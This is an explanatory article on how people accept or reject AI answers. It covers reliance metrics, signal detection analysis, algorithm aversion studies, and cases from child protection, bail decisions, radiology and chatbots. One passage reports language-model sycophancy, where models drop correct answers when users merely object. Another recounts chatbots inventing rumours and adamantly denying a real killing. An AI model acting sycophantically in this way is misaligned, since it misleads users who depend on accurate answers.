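# Motivated rejection of AI outputs and calibrated user trust

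## What happens when a user dislikes an AI answer

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in fluent prose, but some of the answers are wrong, so users have to decide which to believe. They often reject an answer because they dislike it or because it conflicts with what they already think. Psychologists and engineers have studied these kinds of decisions for decades, first with autopilots and statistical forecasts, and more recently with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of the recent work concerns people who believe chatbots too readily. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) call the opposite failure, rejecting correct answers, understudied, and they think it can do as much harm.

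Two invented exchanges show the difficulty. In the first, a woman who has taken vitamin C every day for six winters asks a chatbot which brand is best for preventing colds. It correctly replies that daily vitamin C does not make most people catch fewer colds. She calls this nonsense, because she used to be ill every January and now she hardly ever is.

A man asks a chatbot what caused last month's warehouse fire in his town. It wrongly replies that there was no such fire. He writes back that this is nonsense, because he watched the roof fall in from across the road.

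Someone who saw only the two conversations would struggle to tell which objection was justified. Both users contradict a confident answer based on their own experience, and neither offers anything a stranger could check. The chatbot's wording doesn't help either. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models produce fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Telling the two cases apart requires checking outside the conversation whether vitamin C prevents colds and whether the warehouse burned.

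### The four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Warranted acceptance | Mistaken rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Warranted rejection |

The woman's reply is a mistaken rejection, which researchers call under-reliance, while the man's is warranted. If he had decided that he must have the wrong town, that would have been over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the same division and reserves "appropriate reliance" for cases where people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

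The table matters to designers because a count of rejections combines its two right-hand cells, rejected correct answers and rejected wrong answers. If a company rewrites its chatbot's answers to sound more persuasive and the rejection rate halves, some of the users it has won over now accept true things they would have dismissed, while others have stopped catching errors. Counting each group requires knowing which answers were correct, and formulas for scoring rejections start with that information.

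Real users also often accept advice only in part. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and let them revise. The final portfolios of the two groups differed by about 37 per cent as much as the two recommendations did. Of the 81 per cent who changed anything, nearly all moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. Classifying responses as acceptance or rejection works well enough for a claim such as "there was no fire", but it simplifies how people respond to advice about amounts.

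### Dislike and disbelief

An unwelcome answer is one the user would prefer to be false or finds offensive. An implausible answer conflicts with what the user already believes, whether or not they care about it. People easily confuse the two. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the false content that models produce, describes users as more ready to accept such content when it fits what they "already believe or want to be true". Beliefs and wishes often coincide, as they do in the vitamin case. But a smoker can find it entirely plausible that smoking shortens lives, however unwelcome the answer is, and a man who is told he has inherited a castle ought to doubt it even if he is pleased.

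Disliking an answer is not a good reason to disbelieve it, but a user who rejects an unwelcome answer may already have had grounds to doubt it. The rejection is therefore not in itself evidence of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, beyond what one's prior beliefs justify. A prior belief is how probable a person thought a claim was before seeing the answer. Separating motivated reasoning from reasonable doubt requires tests designed for that purpose. Users may also reject an answer because of perceived slant, the political or other lean they see in it, whether or not it is there. For example, a user who sees a slant in an answer about immigration may dismiss the answer without considering its claims.

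Checking a claim against what one already believes is a sensible defence against error. Suppose a chatbot answers nine out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, whether the correct answer is yes or no. When it makes a claim, a person should multiply the odds they gave that claim by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). The man at the warehouse might allow one chance in a thousand that there was no fire, in case he has muddled the dates. After the chatbot denies the fire, he should raise that chance to just under one in a hundred. He is right to keep believing what he saw, whereas a user with no beliefs of his own would have accepted the error.

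Now give the woman the same rule. She starts out with one chance in twenty that vitamin C does nothing for colds. The chatbot's answer should lift that to about 32 per cent, so she still thinks that the chatbot is probably wrong, and by her own lights she has done nothing foolish. The trouble lies further back. The man saw the fire, whereas the woman never saw the six winters she would have had without the tablets. The rule takes the prior belief as given and has no way to repair a bad one. (If she comes away exactly as sure as she was before, that is a different matter, and prior belief alone does not explain it.)

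A wrong belief also leads people to accept errors that agree with it. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people failed to check search results that confirmed their existing beliefs. Their own experiment gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants who felt more familiar with a topic did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. This is weak evidence because it is a correlation based on self-ratings and six deliberately tricky questions. Still, it suggests that feeling familiar with a topic doesn't protect people from a chatbot's mistakes.

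### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for describing users' trust in AI comes largely from research on machines in cockpits and factories. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) tried to explain why people depend on automation too much in some places and too little in others. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a failed navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See called the first failure misuse and the second disuse, terms they took from Parasuraman and Riley (1997).

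The main step in "Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" (Lee and See, 2004) is to separate trust from reliance. It treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, but intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may leave a trusted system switched off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A clerk may use a tool all day despite distrusting it, because the office has nothing else.

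In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after talking with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks that trust fails to influence people, because the chatbot gave participants little to resist. When it named an amount, it named almost the same one as the human advisers did, and it affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for humans. The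 result does show that a high trust rating alone is a poor guide to what people will do.

It also does not show whether they are right to do it. Raees and Papangelis make this complaint about much of the field. A person who accepts everything a highly accurate system recommends will look well served by their trust, but will have exercised no judgement. Designers should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the answer is to be right. Lee and See divide this idea into calibration, in a narrower sense, which is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. For example, a person might give a chatbot 70 per cent credence on every subject, when it is right 95 per cent of the time on geography and 45 per cent on local news. If they ask equally about both, their trust is correct on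 average but does not help them decide which answer to doubt.

Yazan and colleagues found that participants who reported more trust in chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Their trust was a general tendency to accept its answers, and it did not help them tell good answers from bad ones.

Checking answers would help, and it took little time or effort in this experiment because every question page had a web-search button. Even so, 63 of the 199 participants consulted no ordinary websites on any of the six questions, while 82 consulted them on all six. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether participants looked it up, so making checking easy does not by itself lead people to check the answers that need it.

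### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two later findings seem to contradict each other, and people often cite them as if they did. One comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies in which participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same forecasts and beat the participants in every study. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts and saw the true result after each one. All participants then chose whose forecasts would determine a cash bonus, and those who had seen the model make mistakes chose it less often. Among participants who saw both the model and a human perform, 83 per cent saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human make mistakes did not lower participants' confidence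 in the human to a comparable degree.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth). They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On a scale from 0 (no movement towards the advice) to 1 (full adoption), the average was 0.45 for those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those told it came from people. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

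The two results are compatible. The 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues showed what happens after people see an algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers cite it as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, which it never claimed. In the 2015 paper's control groups, participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose themselves.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a later meta-analysis of 163 studies, reports that people modestly prefer AI (by 0.27 standard deviations) when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal tailoring. If either condition is missing, they prefer humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan's account of the same work gives sales forecasting as a task where people favour the AI. People probably prefer humans for questions about their own bodies, at least if they think their bodies are special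 cases. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of consumer experiments and found an average aversion of 0.21, which they described as fast-changing and often an artefact of research methods. Designers can infer little from that average about how users will receive a particular chatbot today.

### From forecasts to chatbots

A user who mistakenly rejects an answer believes she has seen the chatbot make a mistake, so if the 2015 pattern holds here, she will trust the next answer less too. But Dietvorst's participants saw the true result each time. The woman in the vitamin C example sees only that the answer conflicts with her opinion, and she never sees a true result that could correct her.

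The forecasting studies also provide little evidence about dislike, because participants had little reason to want a particular answer. For example, another task was to predict which American state has the most airline passengers. People may find advice on such a question implausible, but they rarely find it unwelcome.

Chatbot answers also differ from forecasts in form. A forecast is one number whose error can be measured, whereas a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. In the donation experiment, the chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with the human advisers' 65, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Logg and colleagues could keep the advice the same and change only its label, but chatbot users also respond to the reasons and tone. Reasons may not always matter.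 In the pension experiment, adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference to how far people followed the advice, although the rationale was a fixed paragraph that participants could not question.

Chatbots can also cite sources, which lets users check an answer against something other than their own beliefs, but people may not follow the links. Yazan and colleagues instructed their chatbot to always provide links, yet only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from them.

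The largest difference is probably that users can argue with a chatbot. The statistical model in the 2015 studies gave the same forecast whatever anyone thought of it. A chatbot's next message depends on the user's objection, and language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models hold on to short factual answers, reports that challenges without supporting arguments cause models to drop correct answers but do not lead them to correct wrong ones. If the two invented exchanges went that way, the chatbot would apologize to the woman and appear to agree with her about vitamin C, so she would keep her belief, and the man would still be arguing about whether there had been a fire.

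## Scoring whether users were right to reject

Scoring rejections requires questions with known answers. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Comparing the participant's first answer, the AI's answer, and the final answer with the correct one shows whether listening to the AI made the participant's answer better or worse. To study unwelcome answers, a researcher should also ask beforehand which answer the participant hopes is true.

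Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for observing whether they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so it accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation.

The first answer matters because someone who agrees with a correct AI may have already known the answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Most of these methods come from tasks with one fixed right answer, according to the review. To use them on a chatbot's paragraphs, a scorer can split the text into separate claims and score those that can be checked.

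### Measures of movement

The simplest score is the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer. Someone who disagreed on 40 questions and switched on 10 has a switch fraction of 0.25. The score would be the same whether the AI was right or wrong on those 10 questions, so it measures how often users switch but not whether they should have.

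For answers that are amounts, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |AI's answer − first answer|

A user who guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, hears 20,000 from a chatbot and settles on 15,000 scores 0.5. The pension savers in the first section, who typically moved about halfway, would score about the same. Like the switch fraction, this measure does not depend on the true answer. If the town has 10,000 inhabitants, the user has abandoned the correct answer and still scores 0.5. She would also score 0.5 if she reacted against the chatbot and settled on 5,000, because the formula ignores direction. The score is undefined when the user's first answer matches the AI's.

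### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that account for correctness. Both use only cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers the cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the user switched to the right answer.
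- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers the cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the user kept the right answer.

A perfect user scores 1 on both. A low RAIR means many mistaken rejections, and a low RSR means a lot of over-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether a user who keeps the same answer relied on the AI or on herself. This is reasonable, but it means neither measure captures a failure that matters here, in which a chatbot confirms a false belief the user already held.

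The two-step procedure may also distort the scores. People who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to accept the AI's answer than people who see it straight away, as most chatbot users do. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. They suggest predicting people's first answers from data on how others did without AI, but these predictions would also be approximate.

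In their experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a text classifier. The classifier was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which gave them enough errors to study. Half the participants saw only the classifier's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

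Without the highlighting, RAIR was 30 per cent and RSR 72 per cent. Participants therefore kept their first answer in 70 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and the AI was right, and in 72 per cent of the cases where it was right and the AI was wrong. These similar rates suggest that participants tended to keep their first answer either way and mostly couldn't recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that they could. With the highlighting, RAIR was 61 per cent and RSR 69 per cent, so participants distinguished right from wrong advice a little better, though the improvement in RAIR was only just significant.

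A gain in RAIR or RSR often comes with a loss in the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of explaining AI advice. Explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Trust had a similar but small effect in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, where participants who trusted the classifier more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR.

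A single overall score can rise even when users get no better at rejecting wrong advice. If an AI is right more often than wrong, users can raise their score just by agreeing with it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one format and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

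### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, can separate a user's skill at spotting wrong answers from their general readiness to reject answers.

In a hypothetical test of 200 yes/no questions, the AI gives 100 answers that users welcome and 100 that they don't. The two sets are otherwise alike, and the AI is right 80 times in each. Users reject 4 of the welcome answers and 36 of the unwelcome ones.

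| | Welcome answers | Unwelcome answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 of 20 (10%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.62 | 0.04 |

On a yes/no question, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Final accuracy on the unwelcome answers is therefore 72 per cent, made up of the 58 right answers that users accepted and the 14 wrong ones that they rejected. Users would have reached 80 per cent by accepting everything, so dislike seems to have made them worse judges.

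Signal detection theory assumes that every answer gives the user some feeling that it is wrong, stronger for some answers than for others. The strength of this feeling follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width, centred higher, for wrong answers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The user rejects any answer whose feeling of wrongness passes a threshold, and the criterion, c, is the position of that threshold measured from the midpoint between the centres. A user with a high criterion seldom rejects anything.

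Both numbers are calculated from the two rejection rates. The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0.

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

For the unwelcome answers, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.275) is −0.60, which gives a d′ of 1.12 and a c of 0.04. For the welcome answers, z(0.10) is −1.28 and z(0.025) is −1.96, which gives a d′ of 0.68 and a c of 1.62. In this example, dislike made users better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, but it also made them much more willing to reject answers in general. The harm from the extra rejections outweighed the benefit of spotting errors better.

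With the same sensitivity, users could have been correct more often than the AI if they had rejected fewer answers. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones here, so users should reject an answer only when a wrong answer is at least four times as likely as a right one to produce a feeling that strong. The best criterion is therefore about 1.24. Users who applied it would reject a quarter of the wrong unwelcome answers and under 4 per cent of the right ones, and would be correct about 82 per cent of the time. A designer who saw only the drop to 72 per cent might try to stop users from objecting, and would lose the benefit of their improved ability to notice errors.

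This analysis assumes bell curves, which one pair of rejection rates cannot test. The counts are also small enough that, if these were real results, the difference of 0.44 in d′ would have a standard error of about 0.59 and could easily be chance. The difference in criterion is more than five times its standard error. An experiment of this size could therefore show that dislike makes people more willing to reject, but showing that it makes them more perceptive would take a much larger one.

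### The break-even error rate

Whether scepticism raises users' scores depends on e, the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. On the unwelcome questions, users gain a point for each wrong answer they reject, an average of 0.70 × e points per question. They lose a point for each right answer they reject, an average of 0.275 × (1 − e). The gains exceed the losses only if e is greater than 0.275 ÷ 0.975, or about 28 per cent.

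If the AI improves while users keep rejecting answers at the same rates, their scepticism begins to reduce accuracy. When the AI errs on 40 per cent of answers, their rejections raise accuracy from 60 to 71.5 per cent. When it errs on 20 per cent, they lower accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent. When it errs on only 5 per cent, they lower accuracy from 95 to just over 72 per cent, and only about twelve of every hundred rejections are warranted. Almost all of the AI's improvement is lost because users, though as perceptive as before, still reject answers at rates that suited a less accurate AI.

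On open questions the break-even point is higher, because a user who correctly rejects one answer may replace it with another wrong one. The break-even point would also shift if the mix of questions changed, or if users changed their rejection rates as they learned how reliable the AI was. A designer would have to measure whether users do this. A test like the hotel-review experiment, where the AI is wrong half the time by design, can make scepticism look useful even if it would do harm in ordinary use. A sounder approach is to combine the rejection rates from the test with the error rate that users actually encounter.

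Schemmer and colleagues state the break-even condition in terms of users' first answers. People outperform the AI if they rightly hold out against it in more cases than they wrongly do, provided that nothing changes where the two agreed from the start. In the invented test, suppose that users' first answers had clashed with 40 of the right unwelcome answers and 16 of the wrong ones, and that all the rejections came from these clashes. Their RAIR would be 45 per cent (18 of 40) and their RSR 88 per cent (14 of 16). They held out rightly 14 times and wrongly 22 times, so they scored lower than the AI. But they got 72 questions right with its help, and would have got only 56 right alone.

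### An invented lie detector

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how people treat an AI that accuses someone of lying. The 373 people in the final sample each read ten short statements about surgery, a car accident or a missed work deadline, and judged whether the writer was telling the truth. Beside each statement was a verdict from a made-up lie detector. The researchers told some participants that the detector was 54 per cent accurate and others that it was 89 per cent accurate, and its verdicts were right at about those rates.

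The detector's verdict appeared on a slider running from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful), with positions nearer the ends showing more confidence. Participants gave their own judgement on an identical slider, which started at 0. The researchers subtracted the detector's rating from the participant's and called the result the deviation. They did not record participants' answers before showing the verdict, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from the experiment.

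Participants deviated more from the accurate detector when it was more confident, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On average, participants ended up 19 points further towards "truthful" than the detector when it called a statement deceptive, but only 5 points further towards "deceptive" when it called one truthful. From the least to the most confident accusations, the deviation rose from 6 points to 40 for the 54 per cent detector and from 8 to 26 for the 89 per cent one.

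To see whether these adjustments helped, Loconte and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a judge rated a randomly chosen true statement as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. A judge who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The curve plots the share of true statements a judge would pass as truthful against the share of lies they would also pass, for every possible cut-off on the slider. Because it covers every cut-off, the AUC reflects how well someone separates truth from lies, however ready they are to accuse.

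The accurate detector alone had an AUC of 0.90, which fell to 0.76 after participants adjusted its ratings. The inaccurate detector had an AUC of 0.54 alone and 0.57 after adjustment, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper's discussion loosely calls these figures accuracies, but an AUC of 0.76 does not mean that participants got 76 per cent of verdicts right. Its conclusion that participants overturned verdicts rather than only softening them still looks sound. If they had all stayed on the detector's side of the midpoint and shuffled the ratings at random within each side, the AUC would still have been about 0.89. For it to fall to 0.76, many of them must have crossed to the other side or stopped at the midpoint.

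Participants with the accurate detector probably still did far better than they would have done alone, even though they lost much of the accuracy it offered. Loconte and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which untrained people detect lies no better than chance. But the experiment had no group working without a detector, so it can't show how much participants gained.

### What the slider does to the confidence effect

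The finding about confidence is less secure than the loss of accuracy. A participant who ignored the detector and left every slider at 0 would deviate by 5 points from an accusation at −5 and by 45 points from one at −45, so her deviation would still grow with the detector's confidence. The limits of the scale add to this effect. Someone facing a rating of −45 can move 95 points towards "truthful" but only 5 points the other way, so even careless answers will fall on the milder side.

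Loconte and colleagues also analysed absolute deviations, the distance from the detector's rating in either direction. The average distance was 13 points greater at the highest level of confidence than at the lowest for accusations, but hardly changed for verdicts of "truthful". Leaving the slider at its midpoint would produce the same rise for both verdicts, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

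A mild tendency to believe people, combined with moving only part of the way toward the detector's rating, could explain the study's result even if confident accusations don't put people off. Suppose another invented participant halves the detector's rating and adds 8 points as the benefit of the doubt. She answers −14.5 to an accusation at −45, a deviation of 30.5, and +5.5 to one at −5, a deviation of 10.5. For truthful verdicts at +5 and +45, her deviations are 5.5 and 14.5. If her answers also scatter by about 20 points around this rule, roughly as much as the real ones did, her average absolute deviation rises from the weaker to the stronger rating by 13 or 14 points for accusations and by about 3 for truthful verdicts. That is close to what the study found, although she applies the same rule at every level of confidence.

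The participants' own ratings support the same conclusion. Adding the average deviation to the midpoint of each confidence band gives their approximate slider positions. With the 89 per cent detector, they rated statements at about +3 after the least confident accusations and about −19 after the most confident. More confident accusations made them more inclined to see a lie, but their ratings moved less than the detector's. With the 54 per cent detector, they hardly responded to its confidence, moving from about +1 to about −6.

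Giving little weight to the stated confidence was not a mistake either. The researchers had assigned it at random, so a verdict near the end of the scale was no more likely to be right than one near the middle. With the better detector, people lost accuracy by overturning its verdicts at all, since it was wrong only about one time in nine.

Participants who thought they could outperform the detector departed further from its judgments, with a correlation of 0.34. Loconte and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains part of the resistance, along with a tendency to assume people tell the truth and a reluctance to accuse anyone falsely. But the researchers asked for these self-ratings after the task, so some people may have rated themselves highly because they had just disagreed with the detector while judging ten statements. The finding that confidence worked differently for the two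 detectors is also fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the 120 people they had originally excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

To test whether confident wording provokes rejection, a designer could repeat the experiment and ask participants for a slider rating before each verdict as well as after it. People who react against a confident accusation would move away from it, towards "truthful", while people who are merely cautious would move towards it but stop short. A designer couldn't distinguish these reactions using only the rating after the verdict.

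## Which errors users' objections catch

The people who overruled the invented lie detector had only a short written statement to judge each case by. Someone who uses AI at work usually knows more than that, and may have information that the system lacks. Whether people object to the right answers or the wrong ones depends heavily on such knowledge, and on whether they ever find out if their objections were right.

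### Knowledge the system lacks

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk tool at its child-protection hotline, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect lead to an investigation. The tool, a much older kind of statistical model than today's chatbots, used county records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would enter care or be the subject of another call. If the score for entering care reached 18, the call was labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

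The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had sometimes seen scores that were wrong, though usually only slightly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls with a mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Because the overall rate includes the mistaken labels, the rate for correctly labelled calls was higher, probably about 71 per cent. Staff therefore rejected 43 per cent of the wrong labels and roughly 29 per cent of the right ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, which means they could tell wrong labels from right ones, but not well.

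Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated calls that deserved a mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed risk of entering care was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who then visited the families tended to agree with staff. In the same band of scores, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Staff were not similarly able to spot scores that were too high, except in the highest band.

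De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records, which contained the correct information, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. This may also explain why they caught scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high. A single alarming entry in a family's history can show that a score is too low, but to show that a score is too high, staff have to establish that the history contains nothing alarming.

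Staff may have departed from faulty scores without realising that any particular score was wrong, since someone who judged each call from the records would disagree with the displayed score mainly where it was faulty. The study also treats the recalculated score as correct, although it is only the model's estimate. A call with a mistaken label may have deserved an investigation for other reasons. Even so, the evidence comes from trained people making real decisions, which few experiments can offer.

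Chatbot users have a similar advantage when something happens after a model's training data ends. Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, died from a gunshot wound at a university event in Utah on 10 September 2025 (Abels and Sanders, 2025, *Charlie Kirk is dead after being shot at a Utah college event*). In January 2026, according to the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group that campaigns against media bias, ChatGPT generated a firm denial that anyone of that name had ever been assassinated. Fox News repeated the group's account in an article about alleged left-wing bias in chatbots.

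Other people reported the same error. A columnist for JNS, a Jewish news agency, asked ChatGPT for four debunked rumours about the killing and did not recognise any of those it gave her. When she asked whether they were real, ChatGPT replied that it had made them up because Kirk had not been assassinated. In a forum thread called *Inaccurate information presented by Brave Leo AI*, a user described a similar denial from the Brave web browser's assistant, which was running a Claude model. A Brave representative confirmed that the company had reproduced the problem in the official Claude and Qwen chat services. The representative blamed old training data but could not explain why the models were so adamant. Since models from several companies made the same mistake, old data is a more likely cause than a political slant at any one company.

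These users were right to object, for the same reason as the man who watched the warehouse burn. But only people who already knew about the killing could complain, so the reports don't show how many others believed the denial. Knowing the main facts gave little protection against more obscure errors about the same event. A NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database describes pro-Kremlin sources claiming that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian blacklist. People spreading the claim cited a false AI-generated summary from Google as proof. Most readers knew that Kirk was dead, but few could have said from memory whether a Ukrainian website had listed him.

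### Experts who overrule a working system

The hotline staff could compensate for a fault in the tool's inputs. When a system is working as intended, an expert who overrules it needs either information it lacks or better judgement about the information it has, and many experts seem to overestimate how often they have either.

American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often see an algorithm's recommendation, which they may override. It is hard to tell whether they are right to do so, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for this problem and applied them to bail decisions in one US city. The data begin in October 2016, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion,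 and Pretrial Decisions*.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. A court would lose these judges' corrections if it banned overrides, but would mostly add errors if it encouraged every judge to use their discretion. To decide whose objections to accept, the court would need each judge's record on past overrides, which takes considerable statistical work to produce.

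Putting judges under pressure did not make them more discerning. A second study by the same three economists, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), examined judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they went back to their usual habits. Although they objected less often before elections, rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

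Radiologists, too, can give an AI less credit than it deserves. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied how radiologists revise their estimates of disease in X-rays after seeing an AI prediction. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, report that the 2023 study found what it called automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own first opinion. The model behind this finding adapts Bayes' rule, the rule for revising odds that the vitamin C example used. In a simplified form it is

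new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is the AI's chance of flagging a diseased X-ray divided by its chance of flagging a healthy one. An exponent b of 1 on this strength gives Bayes' rule, and a b below 1 means the person underreacts. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease, and an AI whose flags have a strength of 9 flags the X-ray. She should raise her estimate to 69 per cent. With a b of 0.5, she would raise it only to 43 per cent and would still think the patient was probably healthy. She could therefore reject a correct answer without disliking it or distrusting the AI in any obvious sense.

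The model also fitted the radiologists better under the assumption that they overlooked the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The AI and the radiologist read the same image, so an ambiguous shadow can mislead both. Neither overlooking this overlap nor discounting the AI's predictions helps a radiologist find its mistakes. A radiologist who discounts every prediction equally resists correct advice as well as incorrect advice, so whether she benefits depends on the AI's error rate.

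In an experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then indicated whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not, and participants could revise their estimates. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They hardly moved when it confirmed a strong belief and moved furthest when it contradicted one, perhaps because an estimate near 0 or 100 leaves the most room to move. The same pattern appeared whether the AI was right or wrong.

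The largest body of evidence on experts comes from medicine. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Two found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice, but experts may also resist good advice. Of the ten studies that compared how often the two groups followed the AI's advice, five found that experts did so less often and five found no clear relationship. Nine studies found that AI improved both groups' performance about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

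Jackson and colleagues explain these mixed results by the difference in skill between the clinician and the AI. A specialist who already outperforms the AI has little to gain from its advice and is right to be wary of it. If the AI is the better diagnostician, the same wariness means she makes fewer correct diagnoses. On this account, expertise makes people more likely to reject advice in general, but not always better at picking out the bad advice. In two of the studies, clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, but the review concludes that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell which recommendations to trust.

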